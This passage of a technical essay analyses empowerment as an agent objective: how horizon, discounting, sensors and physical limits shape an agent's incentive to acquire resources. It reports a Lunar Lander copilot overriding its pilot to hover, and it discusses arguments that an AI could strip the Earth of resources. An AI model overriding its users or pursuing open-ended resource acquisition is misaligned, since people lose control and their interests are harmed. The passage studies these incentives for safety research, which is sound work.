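| 100 | 14.30 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |

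The centre's advantage is greatest at five steps. With 18 steps, the agent can walk from any corner to the opposite one, so it can reach all 100 cells from any cell. All states then have the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

### The "Tragedy of the Greek Gods"

Salge, Glackin and Polani describe the effects of very short and very long horizons in the maze from the first experiments. With a horizon of one step, only the walls next to the agent affect its empowerment, so a tiny room can score as high as an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach any of the 100 cells from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere. This is the maximum possible, but because it is the same in every cell, it no longer gives the agent a basis for choosing where to go.

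Better senses can have the same effect. If the agent could sense every action it had ever taken, all 5ⁿ action sequences would have distinguishable results, and its empowerment would be n log₂ 5 in every cell. In both cases, one side of the channel is so much larger than the other that the smaller side determines the capacity in every state. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An all-knowing and all-powerful agent sees no important differences in the world, so it has to act through avatars with limited knowledge and power, much as the gods intervened through human fighters in the Trojan War. They conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if its senses and actions are limited, but they leave open how to choose those limits.

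Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, ran into the problem in a small grid world, where 32-step empowerment was nearly uniform. They trained agents to seek empowerment first and to reach particular cells afterwards. Agents learned the later task less efficiently if the horizon had been too short or too long. Their remedy, discounted empowerment, adds up the values for many horizons:

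E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

The sum runs up to the length of an episode, and λ is a weight of at most 1. In a closed room, the terms for long horizons are the same in every cell and cancel out when the agent compares cells, so the comparison depends only on the terms for short horizons. Schneider and colleagues used λ = 0.95 throughout and found that its exact value made little difference, whereas the choice of a single n mattered a lot.

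The flatness of the landscape also depends on counting only the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories and give the total in bits per window of T steps, so their measure keeps growing as the window lengthens. In the closed room, an agent at the centre can trace more paths than one in a corner, however long the window is, and its advantage grows towards about 3.6 bits. The corner has fewer distinguishable paths because the trajectories record positions, so walking into a wall looks the same as waiting. If they recorded actions instead, the two would differ and the landscape would be flat again.

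### When flatness removes the wish for resources

An agent in a flat landscape has no reason to move anywhere. It may still have a reason to acquire resources, depending on whether it can get back what it lacks.

If the closed room contains one coin that the agent can pick up, carry and put down in any cell, there are 10,000 combinations of agent and coin positions with the coin on the floor, and another 100 states with the agent carrying it. With 56 steps, the agent can always fetch the coin, leave it in any cell and walk to any other cell. It can therefore reach all 10,100 states, so its empowerment is 13.3 bits whether or not it is holding the coin, and it has no reason to pick the coin up or guard it.

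Suppose that instead of the coin, the agent has a tank of fuel that it can burn but never refill. If walking uses no fuel and the agent can read the gauge, an agent with m units can reach 100(m + 1) outcomes. A tenth unit therefore adds 0.14 bits, even if the horizon is a thousand or a million steps. The agent's empowerment depends on how much fuel it has but not on where it is.

Over a very long horizon, empowerment in a deterministic world depends on how much the agent could ever reach. A resource matters if the agent could reach less without it, even given unlimited time. An agent with a long horizon would therefore take much more care of its last barrel of fuel than of a tool it can always find again. It would also have a reason to pick up a coin that was about to roll down a drain. Free energy, one of the basic resources on Omohundro's list, is like the fuel because an agent that uses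 it up cannot get it back from the same source. Flatness therefore doesn't weaken the incentive to acquire irreplaceable resources, which is where that incentive matters most.

### Steady income

An agent can also replace what it spends by earning more. Suppose it has m identical coins, receives r more at each step and can give away as many as it likes. After n steps it can hold any number from 0 to m + rn, so its empowerment is

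log₂(m + rn + 1)

One more coin in hand adds about 1.44/(m + rn + 1) bits, and this gain shrinks as the horizon lengthens. The next table shows the effect of doubling either the coins or the income of an agent that has 100 coins and earns 10 per step.

| Horizon (steps) | Gain from doubling the stock (bits) | Gain from doubling the income (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
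| 100 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A longer horizon thus makes savings less valuable and sources of income more valuable. One extra coin of income per step is worth exactly as much as n extra coins in hand. With a horizon of a thousand steps, this agent would lose almost no empowerment if somebody stole half its savings, but it would gain nearly one bit by acquiring a second mine or job.

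The logarithm causes this dilution, so the dilution disappears when the agent can use each coin to buy a separately settable memory cell at a fixed price. If the agent has time to write the cells, its empowerment is then about m + rn + 1 bits, and each coin it already holds adds one bit at any horizon.

### Compound growth

Savings keep their value if they grow in proportion to their size. With a growth rate of g per step, m coins become m(1 + g)ⁿ coins, and empowerment is roughly

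log₂ m + n log₂(1 + g)

The stock and the horizon now appear in separate terms. Doubling the stock adds 1 bit over any horizon, because every coin in the stock grows at the same rate. At 5% per step, 100 coins become about 13,150 after a hundred steps, which gives 13.7 bits, and 200 coins give 14.7. With the steady income of the previous example, the second hundred coins added only 0.13 bits over a hundred steps.

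A higher growth rate becomes more valuable as the horizon lengthens. Raising it from 5% to 6% adds 0.0137 bits for each step of the horizon, so once the horizon exceeds 73 steps, the agent gains more from the extra percentage point than from doubling its stock.

Most savers have both income and growth. If the agent receives r coins at the end of each step and everything it holds grows at rate g, it finishes with

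(1 + g)ⁿ(m + r/g) − r/g

An income of r coins at growth rate g behaves like an additional stock of r/g coins. For example, an income of 10 coins at 5% growth is equivalent to 200 coins in hand, so an agent that doubles its savings from 100 to 200 coins increases its effective stock from 300 to 400. This increase is worth about 0.42 bits over a long horizon, and lengthening the horizon further doesn't reduce that value.

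Growth also gives the agent a reason to acquire resources early. A coin it acquires now becomes (1 + g)ⁿ coins by the end of the horizon, while a coin it acquires at the last moment remains one coin. Linear growth in income gives no such advantage to acquiring coins early. The compounding formula assumes that growth can continue for the whole horizon, which requires a world with enough room for it.

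### One flip per step

Switches gave one bit each when the agent had time to set them all. Now suppose it can flip only one switch per step, or wait. In n steps it can reach any setting that differs from the present one in at most n switches. There are C(N, i) ways to choose which i of the N switches end up changed, so the number of outcomes is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

(When n is larger than N, the sum simply stops at C(N, N) and comes to 2ᴺ.)

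| Horizon (steps) | 100 switches (bits) | 200 switches (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 44.1 | 54.4 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 99.1 | 158.9 | 59.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 199.1 | 99.1 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

With a horizon of one step, going from 100 to 200 switches adds one bit, as doubling a large pile of coins would. With 200 steps, it adds 100 bits. When the horizon of n steps is much shorter than the number of switches N, there are roughly Nⁿ/n! outcomes, so doubling the switches adds about n bits. Once the agent has time to flip every switch, each one adds a full bit. The marginal gain from the same resource can therefore shrink steeply over a short horizon and stay constant over a long one.

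When the horizon is short, an agent gains more empowerment from doing more in each step than from having more things to act on. With 100 switches and a single step, an agent that can flip two switches at once instead of one can reach 5,051 outcomes instead of 101, which adds 5.6 bits of empowerment. Another hundred switches would add only 1 bit. A short horizon therefore weakens the incentive to accumulate equipment such as switches, but strengthens the incentive to acquire extra hands, motors or anything else that lets the agent do more at the same time.

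### Discounting empowerment over time

The horizon limits how far ahead the agent looks when it measures the empowerment of a single state. The discount factor, γ, settles how much the empowerment of later states counts. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, have the agent maximise the expected value of

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

where E(sₜ) is the empowerment of the state at step t. To calculate E itself, they replace the fixed horizon n with a random one. A skill runs until a chance event stops it, with a probability of 1 − γ at each step, and the state in which it stops is the outcome. Ji and colleagues used essentially the same definition in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. With γ = 0.5 a skill stops after a step or two on average, and with γ = 0.95 after about 20.

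In small grids with a wall and a door, the length of the horizon changed which positions had the highest empowerment. In one grid, these were the middles of the two halves at γ = 0.5, but the door at γ = 0.95, where the horizon is longer. The door gives access to the other half, which is useful only to an agent with time to go there.

In these definitions, the discount factor determines both how far ahead the outcomes inside E lie and how much weight later states get in the sum. A designer could use a different value for each purpose, and Schneider and colleagues likewise stress that their λ is not equivalent to the ordinary discount factor.

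Suppose a resource adds D bits to the agent's empowerment at every step from now on. Its total value is

D + γD + γ²D + … = D/(1 − γ)

If a resource adds D bits of empowerment at every step, and the agent discounts each future step by a factor of γ, the resource adds D/(1 − γ) bits in total. Acquiring it is worthwhile if that total is greater than c, the number of bits the agent gives up once to get it. The total is 10 times D if γ = 0.9, 100 times D if γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times D if γ = 0.999, so a small gain per step can justify a large sacrifice. For example, going from 100 outcomes to 101 adds only 0.014 bits per step, but an agent with γ = 0.999 gains about 14 bits in total.

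An agent might have to walk through a cramped tunnel where its empowerment is 2 bits lower than usual for five steps. With γ = 0.99, it would enter the tunnel for a permanent gain of just over 0.10 bits on the other side, but with γ = 0.9 it would need a gain of 1.39 bits. A greedy controller, which considers only the empowerment of states one step away, would never enter the tunnel if it could stay outside.

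Greedy agents can also fail to notice resources. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can see and push. Empowerment is higher near the box, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the box is beyond the agent's horizon, it doesn't affect empowerment, so a greedy agent has no reason to approach it. An agent that maximises the discounted sum can plan a route to the box from much farther away, because the sum includes states near the box.

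A short empowerment horizon therefore doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. With a horizon of one step, the second hundred switches add about 1 bit per step, but for an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the discounted total is nearly 1,000 bits. With a horizon of 200 steps and γ = 0.5, the same switches add 100 bits per step, but the discounted total is only 200 bits.

The formula D/(1 − γ) applies only if D stays constant, which is not always realistic. For example, if the agent with 100 coins and an income of 10 per step has a horizon of 10 steps, a second hundred coins adds 0.58 bits at first. After a hundred steps of saving, it adds only 0.12 bits, because the agent is richer by then. If the agent's wealth compounds without other income, doubling its stock still adds 1 bit at every step, so D is constant and the formula applies.

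### Danger, noise and feedback

In a deterministic world where the agent can wait, a longer horizon never lowers empowerment, because the agent can go to a cell early and stay there. Danger changes this. Suppose an agent on the open grid has a 1% chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. Information about its actions gets through only if it survives, so its empowerment is

0.99ⁿ × log₂(2n² + 2n + 1)

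Suppose an agent on an open grid can stay put or move to one of four neighboring cells at each step, with a 1% risk of dying per step. Its empowerment, multiplied by its chance of surviving to the horizon, peaks at about 8.1 bits with a horizon of 27 steps and falls to 5.2 bits at 100 steps. At 100 steps, a shelter that halved the risk of death would add 3.4 bits, while doubling the number of cells within reach would add less than 0.4. A long horizon can thus make protection much more valuable than extra room.

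Agents can often avoid a danger by reacting to it. Open-loop empowerment ignores this ability, because it assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, let each action depend on what the agent has sensed up to that point. They define process empowerment as

max I(A₀, S₁, A₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, Aₙ₋₁; Sₙ)

where the agent chooses the best set of rules for reacting, and the information is about the final sensor reading, Sₙ. Without noise, process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment. The formulas for coins and switches therefore stay the same.

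With noise, open-loop and process empowerment can lead an agent in opposite directions. In Tiomkin and colleagues' main example, a three-cell bridge over deadly water connects a small area to a much larger one. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge, so a greedy agent would stay on the small side. Process empowerment rose all the way across, because an agent that can correct its course has a reasonable chance of reaching the larger area.

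A longer horizon gives noise more chances to disrupt an open-loop agent's plan. If each step has a 30% chance of wind, a fixed plan of ten steps runs undisturbed less than 3% of the time. Resources at the end of a long, risky route therefore look much less valuable to this agent than to one that can adjust along the way. When Tiomkin and colleagues increased the noise, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment both fell, but the gap between them widened.

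An acknowledged drawback of process empowerment is that it also counts the influence of noise that the agent observes. Suppose an agent has no choices and receives either one coin or none at each step, with equal probability. Its balance after the first step gives 0.5 bits of information about its balance after the second, so its two-step process empowerment is 0.5 bits although it controls nothing. Maximising process empowerment could therefore give an agent a reason to prefer fluctuating windfalls to a steady income, even if it had no influence over either. The closed-loop measure of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is zero in the coin example, because it counts only the information that actions add to what can be predicted from earlier states.

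### Hovering and landing

Jacob Cannell, who argues that AI systems should aim to empower people, uses a spacecraft to illustrate how the horizon affects the best plan. His example responds to an experiment with the game Lunar Lander, in which researchers trained a computer copilot to help people land without crashing and rewarded it partly for the pilot's empowerment. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, since landing would have left the pilot with fewer options.

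Cannell replies that hovering maximises empowerment only over a short horizon. He imagines a more realistic mission in which fuel is limited, running out means a fatal crash, and the crew can keep working for years after landing. Over that longer horizon, landing safely and saving fuel gives the most empowerment.

Suppose hovering for one more step gives an agent 4 bits more than standing on the ground, but burns a unit of fuel that would have added 0.05 bits to every later step. In the discounted sum, saving the fuel is worth 0.05γ/(1 − γ) bits. With γ = 0.95 that is 0.95 bits, so the agent hovers. With γ = 0.99 it is 4.95 bits, so the agent lands at once. The longer horizon makes the agent land earlier because it raises the value of the remaining fuel. If the fuel had no use on the ground, even a very patient agent would hover until the last moment at which it could still land safely.

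A critic of Cannell's argued that the cut-off is hard to choose, because one that is too short makes the agent short-sighted and one that is too long makes it keep collecting money without ever spending it. The concern about long cut-offs holds for savings that compound and for fuel that can't be replaced. With steady income, however, each coin in hand matters less as the horizon lengthens.

Cannell replied that much apparent spending only converts one kind of empowerment into another. Someone who pays for an evening with friends gives up financial options and gains social ones. He accepted that buying an expensive meal to eat alone at home does trade long-term empowerment for short-term pleasure, and an agent that maximised only empowerment would have no reason to buy it. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use one policy to gather empowerment and separate policies, or skills,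 to use it up. Partway through each training episode, the program switches from the gathering policy to one of these skills.

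## How do the size of the world and the agent's senses set the ceiling?

In a closed room of 100 cells, an agent that senses only its position can have at most 6.64 bits of empowerment, however long its horizon. A larger world raises that ceiling by an amount that depends on whether the agent gains more places it can be or more things it can change.

### More places or more parts

If only the agent's position varies, a world with M places has a ceiling of log₂ M bits, and doubling the number of places adds one bit. If the world consists of N independent parts with q settings each, it has qᴺ possible states and a ceiling of N log₂ q bits, so doubling the number of parts doubles the ceiling.

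A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has ten thousand times as many cells as the 10 by 10 room, but its ceiling is only three times as high, at 19.9 bits. A memory with a million cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has a ceiling of a million bits. To match it, the grid would need 2^1,000,000 cells, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

The memory does so much better because all its cells hold something at once, while the agent on the grid can be in only one cell at a time. The difference disappears if the agent has enough objects to put down. Suppose it can place identical boxes on a floor of 100 cells, at most one per cell, and keep unused boxes in a store. Ignoring the agent's own position, one box gives 101 outcomes, or 6.7 bits. Ten boxes give 44.1 bits, fifty give 99.1, and a hundred give exactly 100, because each cell can then be full or empty independently of the others.

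The second fifty boxes together add only 0.9 bits, and a 101st would add nothing. This is real saturation, and the small floor causes it. On a floor of 200 cells, the second fifty boxes would add 40.2 bits. If an agent with fifty boxes on the small floor acquired another hundred cells instead of more boxes, it would gain 59.8 bits. An agent that has reached the ceiling for one resource can therefore still have a strong incentive to acquire another.

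Extra floor also adds more empowerment when the agent can move more things. If the agent can move 99 different objects as well as itself, and they can share cells, doubling the floor adds 100 bits instead of one.

### The box experiment

Klyubin and colleagues examined how perception affects empowerment by placing one box on an infinite grid. The agent could always sense its own position and had a horizon of five steps. Without the box, it could reach 61 cells in that time, which gave it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. They calculated the agent's empowerment in each cell near the box for four versions of this world.

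| | Agent perceives the box | Agent doesn't perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box that never moves | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Box that the agent can push | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A box that never moves puts up to three of the 61 cells out of reach, and perceiving it makes no difference because the agent can't change it. A box that the agent can both push and perceive raises the number of outcomes to as many as 221. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, the empowerment landscape is flat, even though the agent's physical abilities are the same. Salge and colleagues point out that perceiving the box only lets the agent tell apart world states it could already bring about.

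A hidden resource can still add empowerment if the agent can see its effects. The hidden box added nothing because it didn't affect where the agent could go. But suppose an agent on an open grid burns one unit of fuel per step and has no fuel gauge. With five units it can reach 61 cells, and with twenty it can reach 841, which gives 9.72 bits. Likewise, an agent that couldn't see its bank balance would still gain empowerment from money if it could see the goods the money bought. A designer who wanted the agent to ignore money would have to hide those goods as well.

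Salge and colleagues suggest steering an agent by choosing its sensors, for example by giving it only a position sensor if it should concentrate on moving around. In Crafter, a survival game in which Ji and colleagues trained empowerment maximisers, the same choice is whether to count an agent's inventory as part of the outcome.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows before it acts. If an agent can reverse any number of 1,000 switches and knows how they are set, it can produce any pattern and has 1,000 bits of empowerment. If it doesn't know, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the final pattern is random whatever the agent does, so its empowerment is zero. Seeing the switches first therefore raises its empowerment by 1,000 bits. This is an extreme case of a general result in *Keep Your Options Open* by Klyubin and colleagues, which is that knowing more about the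 current situation can raise average empowerment and never lowers it.

### Evolving a better sensor

Klyubin and colleagues also used an evolutionary algorithm to find the sensors that give an agent the most empowerment. As in their experiment with evolving moves, the world was an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre. This time the moves were fixed. The agent could stay put or step into one of the four neighbouring cells, and its horizon was four steps.

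A sensor consisted of up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent. It reported only which detector picked up the strongest signal, so a sensor with 20 detectors had 20 possible readings. The algorithm began with five random sensors, added or deleted detectors to produce variants, and kept the best five in each generation. A sensor's score was the agent's four-step empowerment minus 0.001 bits per detector.

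Klyubin and colleagues ran the search for several starting positions. At the source and ten cells to one side of it, the best sensors reached 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, the most that 20 readings allow. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps (5.36 bits), so the limit on detectors capped its empowerment. At 20 cells from the source along both axes, the best sensor gave only 2.807 bits, because four steps barely change the direction of a distant source.

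The best layout also changed with distance. Up to 11 cells from the source, the detectors formed a compact blob that gave the agent its rough position relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they formed an arc that gave only the direction.

The penalty per detector was too small to have much effect near the source. Going from 19 to 20 readings adds 0.074 bits, which is 74 times the penalty for a detector. If every further detector had added one more outcome, adding detectors would have been worthwhile until there were more than 1,400. With a penalty of 0.1 bits each, the best number would have been 14.

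These gains shrink because the sensor reports only the winning detector, so each new detector adds just one possible reading, as a new cell adds one place to a grid. If each detector separately reported whether the signal was above some threshold, 20 detectors would have up to 2²⁰ joint readings, and each additional one could raise the sensor's limit by a full bit. The agent still could not exceed 5.36 bits in this world, because it could reach only 41 cells. Ordinary sensors can have very high limits, such as 8 million bits for a camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness.

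### Raising one's own ceiling

An agent can raise both the sensor-side and action-side limits on its empowerment by acquiring new hardware. Each independent on/off sensor adds one bit to the sensor-side limit, while doubling the number of actions available at each step adds one bit per step of the horizon to the action-side limit. Raising only the higher of the two limits does not increase the agent's empowerment.

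In Klyubin and colleagues' evolution experiments, the evolutionary algorithm chose the agents' hardware. Whether an agent would itself choose to acquire a sensor depends on how its program calculates empowerment. If the program uses a fixed list of sensor readings, a new camera raises the score only if it improves the agent's control over something on that list. If the program adds the camera's readings to the list, the ceiling rises, and an agent that can predict this has a reason to acquire the camera. A small sensor therefore guarantees a low ceiling only if the agent can't change what counts as its sensor.

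### Continuous worlds

In a continuous world, the number of distinguishable outcomes depends on the agent's precision. If an agent can set and read its position on a one-metre track to the nearest millimetre, it has about 1,000 outcomes, or 10 bits. Extending the track to one kilometre would raise this to 20 bits, and so would improving the precision to one micrometre, because each change multiplies the number of outcomes by 1,000.

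If an agent's actions and senses were perfectly precise, its empowerment would have no ceiling, because it could encode any amount of information in the digits of a single action and read it back.

Real systems always have noise, but a simulation may have none apart from the computer's rounding of numbers. Researchers then have to add noise or divide the continuous range into bins, and either choice can set the ceiling. Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of an agent balancing a pole on a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right at each of ten steps, which gives 1,024 action sequences and a limit of 10 bits. They divided the pole's final angle into 101 bins, which lowered the ceiling to 6.66 bits. With 10,001 bins, the ceiling would have been the 10 bits set by the number of action sequences.

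Bins can also create differences that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a uniform line. If the researcher rounds its position to the nearest whole number, the agent appears to have more empowerment at 1.5 than at 1.0, because one step from 1.5 can change the rounded value. With too many bins, every action may seem to have its own outcome, and all states get the same empowerment.

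### High empowerment with little use

Ji and colleagues' proof that any number of skills can fit into a tiny region also shows how little use such skills may be. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, they consider an agent with K skills, each of which takes it straight to a different destination and keeps it there. A skill stops at a random time, as in their usual definition. With probability γ the agent has reached its destination by then, which reveals the skill it was using. Otherwise it is still at the start, which reveals nothing. Its empowerment is therefore

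γ log₂ K

In a continuous world, K can be as large as one likes, even if all the destinations lie inside a ball of radius ε.

Suppose the agent is given a new reward that depends on its position and changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. No two destinations are more than 2ε apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With a million skills and γ = 0.95, the agent has 18.9 bits of empowerment. If the ball has a radius of one millimetre and the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the agent's best skill earns less than 0.002 units more than its worst.

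Finite worlds are more favourable. Ji and colleagues measure adaptation by the average reward of the best skill once the agent learns what the reward is. They prove that this average is at least a fixed multiple of the information the skills carry, provided the states' rewards are independent draws from bell curves of equal variance.

The result guarantees only a minimum, so a state with more empowerment can still be worse for adaptation. In one of their examples, the agent can reliably reach either of two destinations from one state. From another state, it can aim for any of three, but it reaches the intended one only 23 times out of 30. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57 bits), but its best skill earns a lower average reward (about 0.80 versus 0.95). The guarantee also fails if rewards depend mainly on things the agent's skills don't affect.

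An empowerment maximiser with enough precision could get as many bits from positioning a grain of sand as from roaming a continent, so it would have less need for land or materials. But those bits would hardly prepare it for ordinary tasks, and preparing an agent for unknown tasks is one of the main reasons to have it maximise empowerment. If its designer measures outcomes coarsely enough that the differences between them are useful for such tasks, the agent again has an incentive to acquire larger things.

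### How high physics puts the ceiling

Physics limits how many distinctions fit into a region of space. According to the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes the energy equivalent of mass, E = mc², which is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules for one kilogram. One kilogram within a radius of one metre can therefore hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits, or more than 10³³ gigabytes.

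At a fixed radius, the bound is linear in energy, so a second kilogram in the same sphere raises it by as much as the first. This continues until the contents collapse into a black hole, which for a radius of one metre takes about 6.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, more than a hundred times the mass of the Earth. The physical ceiling is therefore very high, and it keeps rising as an agent gathers more matter.

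It isn't obvious that the Bekenstein bound applies to empowerment, which is a channel capacity. The widely accepted proven version concerns a particular measure of entropy, and Hayden and Wang (2023) call the idea that the bound limits information in general "folklore". In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, they tested whether it also limits channel capacity.

In Hayden and Wang's model, a stationary sender excites one of several kinds of particle, and an accelerating receiver with access to only part of space tries to work out which. The acceleration makes empty space appear warm to the receiver, which adds noise. The capacity for ordinary bits stayed within the bound, but the capacity for zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource used for identifying quantum states, grew without limit as the number of kinds of particle increased. When Hayden and Wang restricted both the sender and the receiver,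 the bound held for every capacity they considered. An agent that acts and senses within a limited region, with limited energy, is restricted as both sender and receiver, so the bound should hold for its empowerment.

Ordinary matter and radiation fall far short of this limit. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates how much information matter could hold if all of it turned into radiation, the form with the most entropy. The number of bits is then proportional to

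E³ᐟ⁴ V¹ᐟ⁴

where V is the volume. Doubling the energy in a fixed volume gives 1.68 times as many bits, while doubling both energy and volume gives exactly twice as many. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre, turned entirely into light, the full formula gives about 1.7 × 10³² bits. That is some 150 billion times less than the Bekenstein bound.

Lloyd estimates that the observable universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits if every degree of freedom of every particle stored information. Including gravity raises the estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits, though he cautions that an accurate figure requires a full quantum theory of gravity, which doesn't yet exist. He puts the capacity of all the computers in the world in 2001 at 10²¹ bits, which he considers an overestimate. That capacity would have to double 229 times to reach 10⁹⁰.

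All these figures are limits on storage, and an agent can control far less than the world around it can store. The air in a room has an enormous number of possible states, but nobody can choose where each molecule goes. An agent that picked one of five moves every second for eighty years could put at most 5.9 billion bits of information into the world, which is less than a gigabyte. An agent with a million independent actuators, each offering five choices per second, could reach that total in 42 minutes. An agent would therefore have a reason to acquire more actuators long before it came near a physical limit on storage.

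### Which limit an agent meets first

The next table compares several sensors for an agent with five actions per step and a horizon of 1,000 steps. The agent's action-side limit is 2,322 bits. The last column gives the lower of the two limits, which the agent may not be able to reach in practice.

| What the agent senses at the end | Sensor-side limit (bits) | Lower of the two limits (bits) |
|---|---|---|
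| One of 16 directions | 4 | 4 |
| Its cell in a 10 by 10 room | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Its cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 room | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Its own cell and those of 99 different objects in the larger room | 1,993 | 1,993 |
| A memory of a million cells | 1,000,000 | 2,322 |
| A camera image of a million pixels | 8,000,000 | 2,322 |

An agent with a very small sensor, or in a small closed room where only its position counts, can quickly reach its ceiling, after which more time or more motors add nothing. With the memory or the camera, the agent's actions limit its empowerment. It would need at least 430,000 steps to reach the memory's limit and 3.4 million to reach the camera's, so for a long time it would gain from anything that let it do more per step.

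Even the low ceilings depend on the details of the model. The 16-direction sensor limits empowerment to 4 bits if the outcome is a single reading. If the outcome includes all 1,000 readings, that limit rises to 4,000 bits and the agent's actions become the constraint. In the closed small room, an agent that could already reach all 100 cells would gain nothing from a faster motor, but a door into the larger room could add 13.3 bits.

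## Does a shrinking gain make an agent stop acquiring?

An agent that gains less from each additional coin still gains something from it. Suppose an empowerment maximiser that can only count its coins has to choose between 1,000 coins and 1,001, both free and certain. It takes 1,001, because the extra coin adds 0.0014 bits. Any agent whose utility f strictly increases with the number of coins, including one with linear utility, makes the same choice. These agents all rank every pair of amounts in the same order, because f(x) is greater than f(y) exactly when x is greater than y.

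If an agent's utility keeps approaching a ceiling without reaching it, the agent still gains from acquiring more. For example, a utility of 1 − e^(−x/100), where x is the number of coins, never exceeds 1 and has almost levelled off by a thousand coins, but each further coin still raises it a little.

A shrinking gain alone doesn't make an agent stop acquiring resources. If an agent can acquire them without giving anything up or taking a risk, and has no conflicting aims, it will take as much when its gains are logarithmic as when they are linear. The shape of the curve starts to matter when acquiring resources requires giving something up, conflicts with the agent's other aims, or involves risk.

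### When acquiring has a cost

Even an agent that cares only about empowerment can face costs. Fetching a coin may mean spending several steps in a cramped tunnel or wearing out a motor. Suppose each coin costs the agent c bits, so that it maximises

log₂(1 + x) − cx

where x is the number of coins. The agent should stop when the marginal gain has fallen to c, which happens at

x = 1/(c ln 2) − 1

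At a cost of c = 0.01 per coin, the logarithmic agent stops at about 143 coins. A linear agent that values each coin at one unit takes every available coin if each costs less than one unit, and none if each costs more.

If each coin takes a tenth as many bits to acquire, the agent stops at about ten times as many coins, and the total stays close to 1.44 bits. The next table gives the stopping points for three of the earlier resources, again assuming that the agent has time to use everything it holds.

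| Cost per unit (bits) | Coins of one kind | Coins to spend on 100 kinds of goods | Independent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33 | None |
| 0.1 | 13 | 1,393 | All available |
| 0.01 | 143 | 14,377 | All available |
| 0.001 | 1,442 | about 144,000 | All available |
| 0.000001 | about 1.4 million | about 144 million | All available |

Each switch adds one bit, so the agent takes all the switches or none unless the penalty for taking one changes along the way. If the penalty is 0.01 bits for the first unit and rises by 0.01 bits with each further unit, the agent stops at 11 units if they are coins and at about 100 if they are switches.

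Patience has the same effect as a lower cost, because the agent incurs the cost of a coin once but benefits from the coin at every later step. At a cost of 0.01 bits per coin, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 stops acquiring at about 14,400 coins instead of 143, and one with γ = 0.999 stops at about 144,000.

The logarithm therefore restrains an agent only in proportion to the cost of acquiring more. An agent that gets better at acquiring things, for example by building machines to do it, lowers that cost and so acquires more before it stops.

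### When the agent has other aims

A competing aim can stop an agent from acquiring more when the gain is small. Suppose an agent with 100 coins also values an untouched meadow at 0.5 bits. If digging up the meadow would yield 10 coins, the agent leaves it alone, because the gain is only 0.14 bits. If digging would yield 100 coins, the gain is 0.99 bits and the agent digs. An agent with a million coins would gain only 0.00014 bits from another hundred, so even a very weak preference for the meadow would protect it. But if each coin buys a memory cell, a hundred more coins are worth 100 bits regardless of how many the agent already has.

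In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a general version of this. They divide the world into regions and let an agent gather resources in one region for use in others. If the agent doesn't care what happens to a region, and resources from it would allow a better result elsewhere, every optimal plan takes some of them. If the agent does care, it still takes some whenever the improvement elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose by changing the region.

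They use this result against the suggestion that powerful AI systems would leave people alone because resources are so plentiful in space. They argue that even with more energy available elsewhere, an AI would have reason to strip the Earth too unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Plentiful energy elsewhere does matter if an agent gains less from each additional unit, because the Earth's energy would then add little to what it already had. The agent would still take that energy if it had no reason not to, but a small disadvantage to taking it or a weak concern for people could be enough to keep it away.

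### Gambles

Suppose an agent with 99 coins can stake them all on a fair coin toss, ending up with either 198 coins or none. A linear agent is indifferent, because it has 99 coins on average either way. An empowerment maximiser that can only count its coins refuses, because keeping them gives log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, while the gamble gives an average of 3.82 bits. It would need an 87% chance of winning to accept.

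This caution also depends on what the agent owns.

| What the agent stakes | Keep 99 units (bits) | Even chance of 198 or none (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of one kind | 6.64 | 3.82 | Refuses |
| Coins to spend on 100 kinds of goods | 195 | 135 | Refuses |
| Independent switches | 99 | 99 | Indifferent |
| Distinct objects in any order | 518 | 615 | Accepts |

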